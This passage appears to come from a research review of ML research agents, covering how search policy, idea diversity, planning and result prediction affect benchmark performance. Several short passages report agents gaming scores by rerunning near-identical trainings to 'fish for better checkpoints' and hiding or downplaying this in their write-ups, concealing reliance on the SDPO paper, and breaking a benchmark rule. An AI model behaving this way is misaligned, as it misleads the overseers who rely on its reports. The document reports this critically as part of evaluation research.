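Diversity nearly doubles the success rate here, with the same number of scripts. But if a better model picked an approach with an 80% chance of suiting the task, five scripts using only that approach would win a medal 78% of the time. Diversity therefore helps most when a model can't tell in advance which approach will work.

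### o1-preview with and without AIDE

The simplest way to test the effect of search is to run the same model with and without a search scaffold. Jiang and colleagues report that the AIDE scaffold raised o1-preview's medal rate almost fivefold on the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench. The share of attempts that beat the median human team rose from 13.6% to 59.1%, and the share that won gold rose from 6.1% to 21.2%.

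Both conditions used the same model, so the scaffold must have produced the gain. But the comparison measures the effect of the whole AIDE loop, and exploration is only one part of it.

AIDE's results on RE-Bench suggest that its exploration was limited. With o1-preview, it was ahead of human experts for the first six hours, and on one task it found a faster GPU kernel than any of nine experts found in 64 hours. The experts later caught up on average. Jiang and colleagues think AIDE's greedy rule, which nearly always improves the current best script, can trap it in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a different approach would do better. On a task of building an agent for programming contests, AIDE tended to repeat small patches instead of finding new strategies. If the greedy rule is the cause, a rule that explores more should raise scores.

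### Changing the search rule

Two Meta studies tested parts of this idea. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, divided an agent into a search policy, which chooses the script to work on next, and a set of operators, which are the prompts that make the model draft, debug or improve a script. They could then change one and keep the other. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1 on the same 22 competitions, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU per run and 20 runs per competition. They compared three search policies:

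- *Greedy search* is AIDE's own rule. It improves the script with the best validation score.
- *Monte Carlo tree search* sometimes returns to branches that look worse but have had less attention.
- *Evolutionary search* keeps a small population of scripts. It favours high-scoring ones as parents, improves one or merges two, and replaces the weakest scripts with the results.

Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root of the tree and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

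Q + c × √( ln N_parent / N ),

where *Q* is the branch's average validation score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the branch, and *N_parent* is the number of visits to the node above it. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose one branch averages 0.80 after eight visits and another averages 0.70 after two, with ten visits to their parent. If *c* is 0, the search picks the branch with the 0.80 average. If *c* is 0.25, the values become 0.93 and 0.97, so the search goes to the neglected branch.

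With AIDE's operators, neither alternative policy did better than greedy search. Medal rates changed only marginally when *c* was set to 0, 0.25 or 0.75. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts also made almost no difference. On these Kaggle competitions, at least, the greedy rule did not limit AIDE's performance.

Toledo and colleagues then wrote a new set of operators, which they call AIRA.

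| Operators | Search policy | Medal rate with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Greedy | 39.8% |
| AIRA | Greedy | 45.5% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 47% |

Changing the operators added 5.7 points, and changing the search policy added another 1.5. In a later experiment with 20 runs per competition, the standard error was 1.5 points. If the standard error was about the same here, the gain from the operators is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and the gain from tree search could easily be chance. With o3 as the model, greedy and tree search again won medals at similar rates.

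The 5.7-point gain could come from exploration, debugging or longer thinking, because the new operators changed more than exploration. To encourage exploration, they gave the model its earlier drafts so that the next one would differ, and called for a simple idea first and more complex ones later. They also gave the debugging step the full history of earlier fixes and included instructions for reasoning models to think through their answers in a structured way. The model's average output doubled.

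In a separate comparison in the study, moving AIDE with o1-preview into Meta's software environment raised its medal rate from 35.2% to 45.9%, with the same model, operators and search policy. This gain was larger than the combined gain from the operators and search policy, although Meta's machines also had a much faster GPU than the original A10.

### Finding a good solution and failing to submit it

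These agents lost more performance to the rule for choosing a final submission than to their search policy. Toledo and colleagues let each agent search as usual, then picked the script with the best test score, which the agent could not see. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 points, so the agents had already produced better scripts than the ones they submitted. Some of this gain is luck, as with any best-of-k score, but wider exploration would not have solved this selection problem.

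Generating more candidates can even lower an agent's medal rate. In runs of 90 hours, AIDE's medal rate levelled off. The AIRA agent with greedy search improved to about 53% and then declined, while the AIRA agent with tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising, so the agents were increasingly choosing scripts that happened to suit the validation data.

When the researchers used the test score to guide the search as well as the final choice, the AIRA agent gained about 15 points with greedy search but only 9.4 with tree search. Exploring more may therefore reduce the harm from misleading scores. A greedy agent may spend hours improving the wrong script because of one such score, while tree search keeps other branches available.

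### Varied ideas and medal rates

The search policy selects which script to develop, but it can't add variety if the model keeps proposing the same thing. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of the proposals in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* They collected 11,000 MLE-bench runs by six models, which took 264,000 GPU-hours and produced about 1.2 million scripts, or roughly 110 per run.

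They looked at the first ideas in each run, at most five, and recorded which type of machine learning model the agent planned to train, such as a decision tree or a convolutional network. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices across the benchmark:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where *pᵢ* is the share of ideas that use type *i*. An agent that divides its ideas equally among eight types has an entropy of 3, and one that uses 16 types equally has an entropy of 4. The measure ignores other kinds of variety, such as different ways of preparing the data.

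Agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57, so entropy accounts for about a third of the variation in medal rates. The correlation was 0.72 with a score that also counts improvements too small to change a medal. But the data points are repeated runs of only 12 combinations of model and scaffold. Better models may also have more varied ideas and write better code, without one causing the other.

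The scaffold also affects the variety of ideas. With o3, two types of model made up 70% of first ideas in AIDE, while the two most common types made up 39% in AIRA's greedy scaffold.

### Lowering diversity on purpose

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the prompts of two AIRA agents to make their ideas less varied. The researchers removed the request for varied ideas and the instructions to move from simple to complex ones, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. Both agents used DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs on each of the 22 low-complexity competitions.

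| Agent | Competitions with at most two types of model in the first five drafts | Valid submissions | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, normal prompts | about 40% | 98% | 45.5% |
| Greedy, similar ideas | about 70% | 92% | 38.6% |
| Tree search, normal prompts | about 40% | 98% | 47.0% |
| Tree search, similar ideas | about 70% | 90% | 38.6% |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with greedy search and 8.4 with tree search. This is the best evidence that exploration matters, because the model, the search policy and the time limit stayed the same in each comparison.

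The cause of the drop gives less support to exploration as a separate explanation. Roughly half of the drop came from two competitions on text normalisation, which is rewriting text such as "3 kg" as spoken words. In those competitions, the less varied agents repeatedly tried to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried methods that worked. Because these two competitions out of 22 account for about half the drop, their medal rate must have fallen by around 40 points.

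Variety therefore helped partly by giving the agent other methods to try when it could not get one to run. This is consistent with the calculation used for debugging, in which fewer valid submissions explain about 38% of the drop with greedy search and 43% with tree search. An agent that was better at debugging, or at estimating how long a script would take, might have needed fewer alternatives.

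Forcing R1 to repeat itself hurt its performance, but another experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that prompting it for more variety does little good. The researchers removed all of the greedy agent's diversity prompts, including its view of earlier drafts, without telling it to repeat itself. They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The medal rate stayed between 44% and 46% at every temperature, about the same as the 45.5% with the diversity prompts.

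Most of the gain from AIRA's operators probably came from changes other than their diversity features, such as better debugging prompts and longer thinking, because the operators still scored about five points higher than AIDE's without those features. This inference is tentative because the two experiments were separate and the appendix doesn't report how varied the ideas were without the diversity features.

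A more recent agent builds variety into the search rule itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a 2026 paper, describes a revised version of AIDE that chooses among strategies for drafting solutions. It favours strategies that have worked well but keeps trying the others, and every five steps it reworks the best script using a different strategy. The revision also cut the typical prompt on MLE-bench to as little as a seventh of its former length, so a higher score for the whole agent would not isolate the effect of the new search rule.

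### Do reasoning models have more varied ideas?

In the MLE-bench data, reasoning models mostly proposed more varied ideas than conventional models. The reasoning models o3 and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, proposed an average of 3.5 different types of model in their first five ideas. Llama 4 Maverick, Devstral and Meta's code model CWM averaged 2.8. Llama 4 Maverick and Devstral are conventional models, but Audran-Reiss and colleagues label CWM as a reasoning model, so reasoning alone does not separate the two groups. The three models with more varied ideas also all come from OpenAI, and may share other training that the rest lack.

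Changing the effort setting of a single model avoids that problem. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification* did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using them to generate more than 300,000 research ideas from keywords. The researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between ideas for the same keyword. Raising effort from low to high increased the average distance by 13% to 36%. Ratings from language models showed no change in the ideas' originality, feasibility or clarity.

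More thinking seems to produce more varied ideas, but a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling matched or exceeded that variety at low effort, with at least 80% fewer reasoning tokens per idea. If variety were the main benefit of extra thinking, changing the prompt could provide much of that benefit with far fewer tokens. The study did not test the ideas in experiments, so it can't show whether the additional variety would have led to better results.

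### Tree search or a single line of work

An agent can also search without keeping a tree, by working on one solution and responding to each result in turn. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, compared the two approaches on 20 tasks from recent machine learning papers. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric but no starting code, and has 24 hours on one H200 GPU. The researchers ran each agent at least ten times per task, using three scaffolds:

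- *One-shot* lets the model draft a single solution.
- *Greedy* builds a tree of solutions with AIRA's operators.
- *ReAct* is a sequential scaffold, in which the model acts, reads the result and decides what to do next.

Lupidi and colleagues call the tree scaffold "parallel" because it keeps several solutions, but each agent still has a single 24-hour run.

Greedy search did much better than one-shot drafting for both CWM and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored higher with greedy search than with ReAct, but CWM scored higher with ReAct, so a tree was not necessary for a good result. The shape of the search may not explain the differences between greedy search and ReAct, because the two scaffolds also ran in different software with different prompts and tools.

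Reasoning models did better than conventional ones both with greedy search and in the one-shot scaffold. A one-shot agent drafts only one solution, so it can't benefit from testing more candidates. At least part of the reasoning models' advantage must therefore come from the quality of each draft, although they may have generated and discarded other ideas in their hidden thinking.

*FML-bench* (2026) compared the search rules of six agents on 18 research tasks in ten areas of machine learning. The simplest agent, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves, matched a much more elaborate tree-search agent overall. Both scored well above the other four.

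### New methods or known ones?

Exploration could lead an agent to a new method, or only to a better choice among methods it already knows. On AIRS-Bench, agents beat the best published result on four tasks in at least one run. Only 1.6% of all results were that good, and most of them came from greedy search. The winning solutions used familiar methods:

| Task | Published method | Agent's method | Published score | Agent's score |
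|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences (accuracy) | One fine-tuned language model | Two fine-tuned language models, combined by logistic regression | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Similarity of two sentences (correlation) | One fine-tuned model with a new training objective | Weighted average of three models | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (accuracy) | Fine-tuned T5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a different language model | 0.85 | 0.88 |
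| Forecasting ride-share data (error, lower is better) | General forecasting model, not trained on this dataset | Standard recurrent network trained on the dataset | 1.185 | 1.153 |

These improvements are real, and much of practical machine learning is combining known parts well. But one would expect them from a search over known options with plenty of computing power.

On harder research problems, implementing ideas was also an obstacle. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) uses problems from machine learning research competitions. The best agent, an experimental Gemini model, improved on the starting solution by only 9.3% as much as people had. *MLRC-Bench* also tested GPT-4o with ideas from human researchers or from a separate agent built on o1, but neither source consistently improved its results. GPT-4o often could not turn a good idea into a working method, so exploring more ideas would have been of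 limited use.

The speedrunning benchmark for small language models supports a similar conclusion. Its hints, which range from pseudocode to a short paper, describe what the next record-holder changed, so the agent doesn't need to discover anything. Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning models in strong scaffolds still struggled to reproduce the improvements, and that changing the search rule made little difference.

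Both results date from the first half of 2025, and models have since become much better at implementing ideas. But OpenAI's more recent test of speeding up a small language model's training measures only the speed-up and doesn't distinguish new methods from careful tuning.

PostTrainBench gives more recent evidence that agents explore narrowly even when they are free to choose. Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models also used reinforcement learning, and only occasionally, as a second stage. The rules did not forbid reinforcement learning, and developers commonly use it in post-training.

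Sticking to fine-tuning may have been a sensible choice. It is quick, easier to get working than reinforcement learning, and fixes the formatting errors that lost the base models many points. A failed attempt at reinforcement learning could use up most of a ten-hour run. But many agents stopped with hours to spare, so a lack of time can't fully explain why they didn't try it after securing a first result. Extra compute widens exploration only if the agent uses it to try a different approach.

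### When a smaller search is better

A better model may need fewer candidates because its first ideas are better, so a large tree may indicate a weaker model. AIDE also counts failed scripts and their repairs as nodes, so a model that is bad at debugging can build a large tree around a single idea.

The MLE-bench data support this objection. Among the models that Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied, those that spent more time on each working solution won more medals. Each run had 24 hours, so models that spent longer on each solution had time for fewer. The researchers think the stronger models were attempting more complex solutions, which take longer to write and train.

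Better scaffolds can also reduce the number of candidates an agent needs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares the agent MLEvolver with two search scaffolds, AIDE and OpenEvolve. On the low-complexity MLE-bench competitions, MLEvolver had a higher average score after 20 iterations than either of the others after 100. It finished with medals in 16 of the 22 competitions, compared with 13 for AIDE and 14 for OpenEvolve. The difference in medals is small enough to be due to chance.

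Ideas can also improve without a larger search. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model writes the code and can ask a second model, the adviser, for ideas. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small adviser, Qwen3-8B, to give better suggestions. On 51 MLE-bench competitions not used in its training, agents with the trained adviser scored about a tenth higher than those with the untrained one. Every agent was limited to 50 steps and one hour.

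Extra candidates can still help a strong agent. On a set of 50 GPU programming problems, MLEvolver's average speed-up rose by 11.9% between iterations 50 and 100, while AIDE's rose by only 0.8%. MLEvolver, the better agent, also needed fewer candidates to take the lead. Brilliantov and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse on MLE-bench when longer thinking left it time for fewer scripts.

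Search can also make up for a weaker model. On AIRS-Bench, gpt-oss-20b did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, a model six times larger, when both used greedy search. Comparing search sizes across models is therefore a poor way to tell whether exploration helps. A fair test keeps the model and the number of scripts fixed and changes only how varied the scripts are.

The experiment with R1 comes closest to this, but R1 dates from January 2025 and often failed to implement its own ideas. A current model would probably have less need for varied ideas as a backup when its code fails. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect the choice of ideas to matter more as agents get better at coding, because they will then be able to test whatever they think of. A possible obstacle is that stronger models produce better individual ideas but add less and less variety as they generate more of them, as *Diversity Collapse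 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found.

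## Planning as a source of the gains

A reasoning model may also score higher because it chooses better experiments before using compute on them. An agent finds bugs and compares approaches largely by running programs, but it does much of its planning before running any. If planning explains the gains, long thinking should be especially useful.

Planning on these benchmarks involves breaking a task into parts, dividing the available time and hardware among them, and predicting which experiment will succeed. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. On PostTrainBench, it might list every step correctly and then start a training job that needs twelve hours when the limit is ten. It might also keep to its schedule but train with a method that was unlikely to work.

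### Plans that agents did not carry out

The early evidence gave little support to the hypothesis that planning is a source of the gains. Starace and colleagues found that models on PaperBench could write sound multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. This fits with o1's score, which mostly levelled off after the first hour. Writing plans was therefore probably not what limited these models in early 2025.

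Models have since become much better at covering everything a paper requires, at least in code. On PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) cites a score of 93.0% that Qwen reports for its Qwen3.8-Max. The agent never sees the rubric, which averages about 400 items per paper, so it has to work out nearly everything the code must do to score that high. Some of the gain may be recall, because the papers date from 2024 and the original code for many is online. The Code-Dev score also doesn't show whether the agent could have run the right experiments in the time available. For o1, the correlation between Code-Dev scores and full PaperBench scores was only 0.48.

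ARE-bench tests whether agents can continue a project without breaking earlier decisions. Lin and colleagues built 75 tasks from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. In each task, the agent takes over partway through, with all the leftover files and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply. It passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, while the other five models each passed less than 40%. Designing studies and running experiments were among the three hardest of the seven research stages for every model.

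In one task, the agent had to repair a broken training script. Two attempts got training running again, but one also changed how the code handled coordinates and calculated the loss, so the script no longer implemented the method in the reference paper. A benchmark that checked only whether the script ran would have passed both attempts.

Three of the models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested deliverable and general standards. Their pass rates fell to between 28% and 40% when the checklist also covered earlier decisions and the existing files. A longer checklist is harder to pass whatever is on it, which explains some of the drop. But the three models scored almost the same on the shorter checklist and differed by as much as 11.6 points on the longer one, so they seem to differ in how well they stick to an existing plan.

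### Budgeting time and money

Agents in 2024 were bad at planning their use of time. Chan and colleagues told their MLE-bench agents the time limit and the hardware, but the agents seldom considered how long their code would run. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in 2025 models with *InnovatorBench*, where agents were impatient and managed resources poorly on 20 tasks from language model research.

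By 2026, agents could check their budgets but still didn't use them well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of their papers. The failures included poor judgment about what is worth publishing, difficulty backing out of dead ends and poor awareness of resources.

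According to R&D World, each agent had $3,000 and could check its remaining money, tokens and time at any point. One spent $1,130 and the other $1,235, about 40% of the budget each. One of them also declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. When the experiment was repeated with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake and quickly spent the full $3,000.

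Leaving money unspent is sensible if no further experiment is worth running, but it is harder to defend when the agent's own reviewer keeps rejecting the work. The main runs used extra-high reasoning effort, so a lot of thinking per call did not produce good budgeting.

### How prediction could replace GPU time

Predicting which experiment will succeed has the clearest link to compute. An agent with four ideas that each take two hours of training to test needs eight hours to test them all. If it can predict the results well enough to pick the best idea, it needs only two hours of training plus the time to think.

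How much this saves depends on how good the predictions are. The formula for choosing a script by its validation score also works for predicted scores. If the agent trains only the script with the best prediction out of *k*, that script will on average be better than a random candidate by

gain = m_k × ρ × σ_q,

where *m_k* and *σ_q* mean the same as before and *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and true quality. If *ρ* is 0, the agent is picking at random and gains nothing.

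If predicted and actual results have a correlation of 0.5, picking the candidate with the best prediction out of 32 gives a gain of 2.07 × 0.5, or about 1.03 standard deviations. Training four candidates and keeping the best gives the same gain. If each prediction takes two minutes and each training job two hours, predicting all 32 results and training the top candidate takes about three hours, compared with eight hours for training four.

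Under the planning hypothesis, more thinking could raise *ρ*, so that the model judges each idea more accurately. It could also raise *k*, so that the model considers more ideas before it writes any code. Raising *k* is exploration within the chain of thought rather than better judgment, and it helps only if *ρ* is above zero.

### MLE-World

In October 2026, Ko and colleagues built MLE-World, a small language model (Qwen3.5-4B) fine-tuned to predict what a machine learning script will print when it runs. It reads the script, the time limit, the installed software versions and a summary of the data. It predicts whether the script will crash and with what type of error, what the log will contain, and what validation score the script will report.

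The training data consisted of 497,056 scripts, with their real outcomes, from AIDE runs on 17 of the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench competitions. Most of these scripts failed, with 52.3% crashing and 7.0% running out of time. MLE-World was then tested on 1,700 new scripts for the same competitions.

| Prediction | MLE-World | DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompted | Most common result for the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
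| Printed output matches the real output | 77.9% | 41.1% | – |
| Correct error type, or no error | 86.4% | 57.2% | 34.2% |
| Validation score within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.2% |

MLE-World did much better than the larger model on all three. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting the competition's most common score was right more than half the time. A 5% tolerance may also be too coarse for choosing between two working scripts. If their true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.92, both predictions can be within 5% and still put the scripts in the wrong order.

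The errors show what a model can and cannot work out by reading code. MLE-World caught every syntax error but was worst at predicting timeouts, which requires estimating running time from the model size, the data size and the number of passes through the data. The MLE-bench agents of 2024 tended to skip this same calculation.

Ko and colleagues then put MLE-World inside AIDE, with another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writing the scripts. At each step the agent prepared four candidates, used the predictions to choose or build one, and ran only that one. They tried five ways of choosing, with three 12-hour runs on each of the 17 competitions.

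| Method | Average leaderboard percentile | Valid submissions | Percentile divided by share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 ± 4.8 | 84.3% | 53.9 |
| Revise a script using its predicted output | 51.3 ± 5.7 | 100.0% | 51.3 |
| Compare candidates in pairs | 47.1 ± 2.8 | 90.2% | 52.2 |
| Merge candidates into a new script | 47.5 ± 3.3 | 100.0% | 47.5 |
| Pick the best predicted score | 50.2 ± 1.8 | 94.1% | 53.3 |
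| Pick the best score plus a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 ± 0.8 | 98.0% | 53.2 |

All five methods averaged higher than AIDE alone. The method with the uncertainty bonus gained the most, 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.5. Each of the other four gains was less than twice its standard error.

The last column suggests where the gains came from. A run without a valid submission scores zero, so dividing the average score by the share of valid runs gives the average among valid runs. None of the methods raised that figure. By this calculation, MLE-World helped because more runs produced a valid submission, so it seems to help more with debugging than with choosing good ideas. As with the medal calculation for MLE-bench, this could hide a real improvement in quality if the extra valid runs came from harder competitions.

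Ko and colleagues also let the agent skip a real run and use MLE-World's predicted output instead when its prediction had high confidence. The agent still ran any script with a new best predicted score, because only a real result could become the final submission. With this rule, the method that revises scripts reached an average percentile of 55.4, which is 22% above AIDE alone, and cut the time spent running scripts from 9.9 hours to 5.7. That score is the highest of ten noisy averages, so it probably overstates the improvement. The reduction in running time is more reliable, since skipping runs reduced running time by 30–40% for all five methods.

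So prediction did replace GPU time within each run, but training MLE-World had already taken 43 hours on eight GPUs, or 344 GPU-hours. At a saving of about 4.3 hours per run, it would take around 80 runs to recover that, not counting the time needed to execute the half a million scripts that produced the training data. AIDE on its own had no access to the results of those scripts.

MLE-World also makes its predictions without a chain of thought, so its results don't show that reasoning improves prediction. A small test on three competitions that MLE-World had never seen is more relevant. DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning correctly predicted the output of 42.1% of scripts, compared with 53.3% for MLE-World, a much smaller model trained on this kind of prediction.

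### Inventing a training method

Kaggle competitions give an agent a score for every script. In open research, feedback is slower and an agent may not know what to measure, so it has to rely more on judgment.

Owen and Bye (2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation. An agent has to invent a method for post-training language models, and the result is compared with a method that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times what an agent gets for one PostTrainBench task.

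Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting baseline, but it also slowed training. After Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and removed gains that fell outside the task, 15% remained, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

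Both agents used some of their GPU time to repeat almost identical training runs and keep the best results. Their logs show that both recognised this would raise their scores through luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

InnovationEval so far has only one task and one human method for comparison. The human researchers presumably published that method because it worked, so an average research project would be easier to match. Owen and Bye also think recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

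### METR's judgment tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a capability update from METR, covers both kinds of work. METR's earlier measurements rate tasks by how long they take people, and the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

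In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first task resembles planning, because designing an evaluation means deciding which experiment is worth running. But a result of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs METR's staff read and how often they would reject a colleague's design. The philosophy task tests the ability to judge an argument, which may have little to do with choosing a training method.

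Training may explain why judgment lags behind coding. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but there is no quick way to check whether a research direction was a good choice. Models may therefore get much less practice at choosing directions than at fixing bugs.

It's unclear whether more test-time compute would help with InnovationEval or METR's judgment tasks. The main InnovationEval results and the reported METR results compare different models, rather than different effort settings or token budgets for one model. The InnovationEval agents had a very large GPU budget, so running many experiments is not enough on its own.

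### Why a chain of thought is weak evidence

Reading what agents write before they act may not be enough to tell whether planning matters. If a model compares three methods in its chain of thought, predicts that the second will train fastest, and then uses it, it might have made the same choice without the comparison. For example, a model that has seen thousands of Kaggle solutions may choose gradient-boosted trees for tabular data whether or not it first writes about alternatives.

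Training gives little assurance that a model's chain of thought states the true reasons for its choices, because the reward for a correct result doesn't depend on whether it does. Reasoning models also write more than conventional ones, so their logs will contain more passages that look like planning, even if those passages don't affect what the model does.

Agents can also leave real influences out of their accounts of their work. Some models that Epoch AI tested later had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score on the task with a method it had derived from a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO or said that it was building on existing work, but it had searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO".

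An agent may later depart from even a sincere plan. The PaperBench agents didn't follow their plans, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a PostTrainBench rule that it had noted hours before.

Chains of thought are still useful for finding some problems. Owen and Bye learned something from the remark about fishing for checkpoints that Fable 5's write-up obscured. Such an admission is easier to trust than a sensible-sounding plan because it counts against the agent's own result.

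### Experiments that separate planning from execution

A better test would change only the plan, for example by having one model write it and another carry it out. A reasoning model and a conventional model give four combinations of planner and executor. If planning explains most of the gains, a conventional model following a reasoning model's plans should do almost as well as the reasoning model working alone.

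On *MLRC-Bench*, GPT-4o did not consistently benefit from an o1-based agent's ideas. This is the closest test of planning on a research benchmark, and it is evidence against planning as the main source of gains in early 2025, but only for a model that struggled to implement ideas. The trained adviser on MLE-bench produced a more positive result. Both planners only supplied ideas and did not manage the agent's time or decide when to drop an approach.

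Another option is to give the agent a plan that is known to work, as Owen and Bye did by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. Fable 5 still did not match the paper's score, and the newer models that had probably memorised the method did not match it either. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

These failures suggest that execution limits even the strongest recent models on this task. If an agent falls short when given the right method, a better choice of method could not have closed the whole gap. But a paper is an incomplete plan, because it describes the method and leaves the agent to decide what to test first and how long to persist. Fable 5.1's decision to give up was a planning mistake, and a bug in its code could have caused it, since a faulty implementation can make a good method score as poorly as a bad one.

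Ko and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment of this kind. They had the agent take its next step from each of 150 points in the middle of AIDE runs, with and without MLE-World's predicted outputs, and kept everything else about the starting point the same.

| Method | Average percentile, code only | With predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Compare candidates in pairs | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Revise a script | 10.4 | 15.3 |
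| Merge candidates | 14.0 | 20.6 |

The predictions helped with all three methods, so information about likely results improves an agent's next step. Scripts that produced no valid output scored zero here too, so much of the gain may again come from avoiding crashes.

The best test of this question would raise reasoning effort only when the agent plans, but no one appears to have published one. AIDE would make it fairly easy to run. A researcher could split AIDE's single request for a plan and a script into two calls, with high effort for the plan and low effort for the script, then compare the result with the reverse. If extra thinking helps mainly by improving the plan, high effort on the plan alone should bring most of the gain with a fraction of the tokens.

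On PostTrainBench, where the agent makes its own plans, a researcher could pause a run after the agent writes its plan, substitute another model's plan, and let the run continue. The main obstacle is the number of runs this would take. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, as it was for GPT-5.1 Codex Max at medium effort, an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference requires about 16 passes through the benchmark for each kind of plan. At 280 GPU-hours per pass, the experiment could use almost 9,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $22,000 to $27,000 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give.
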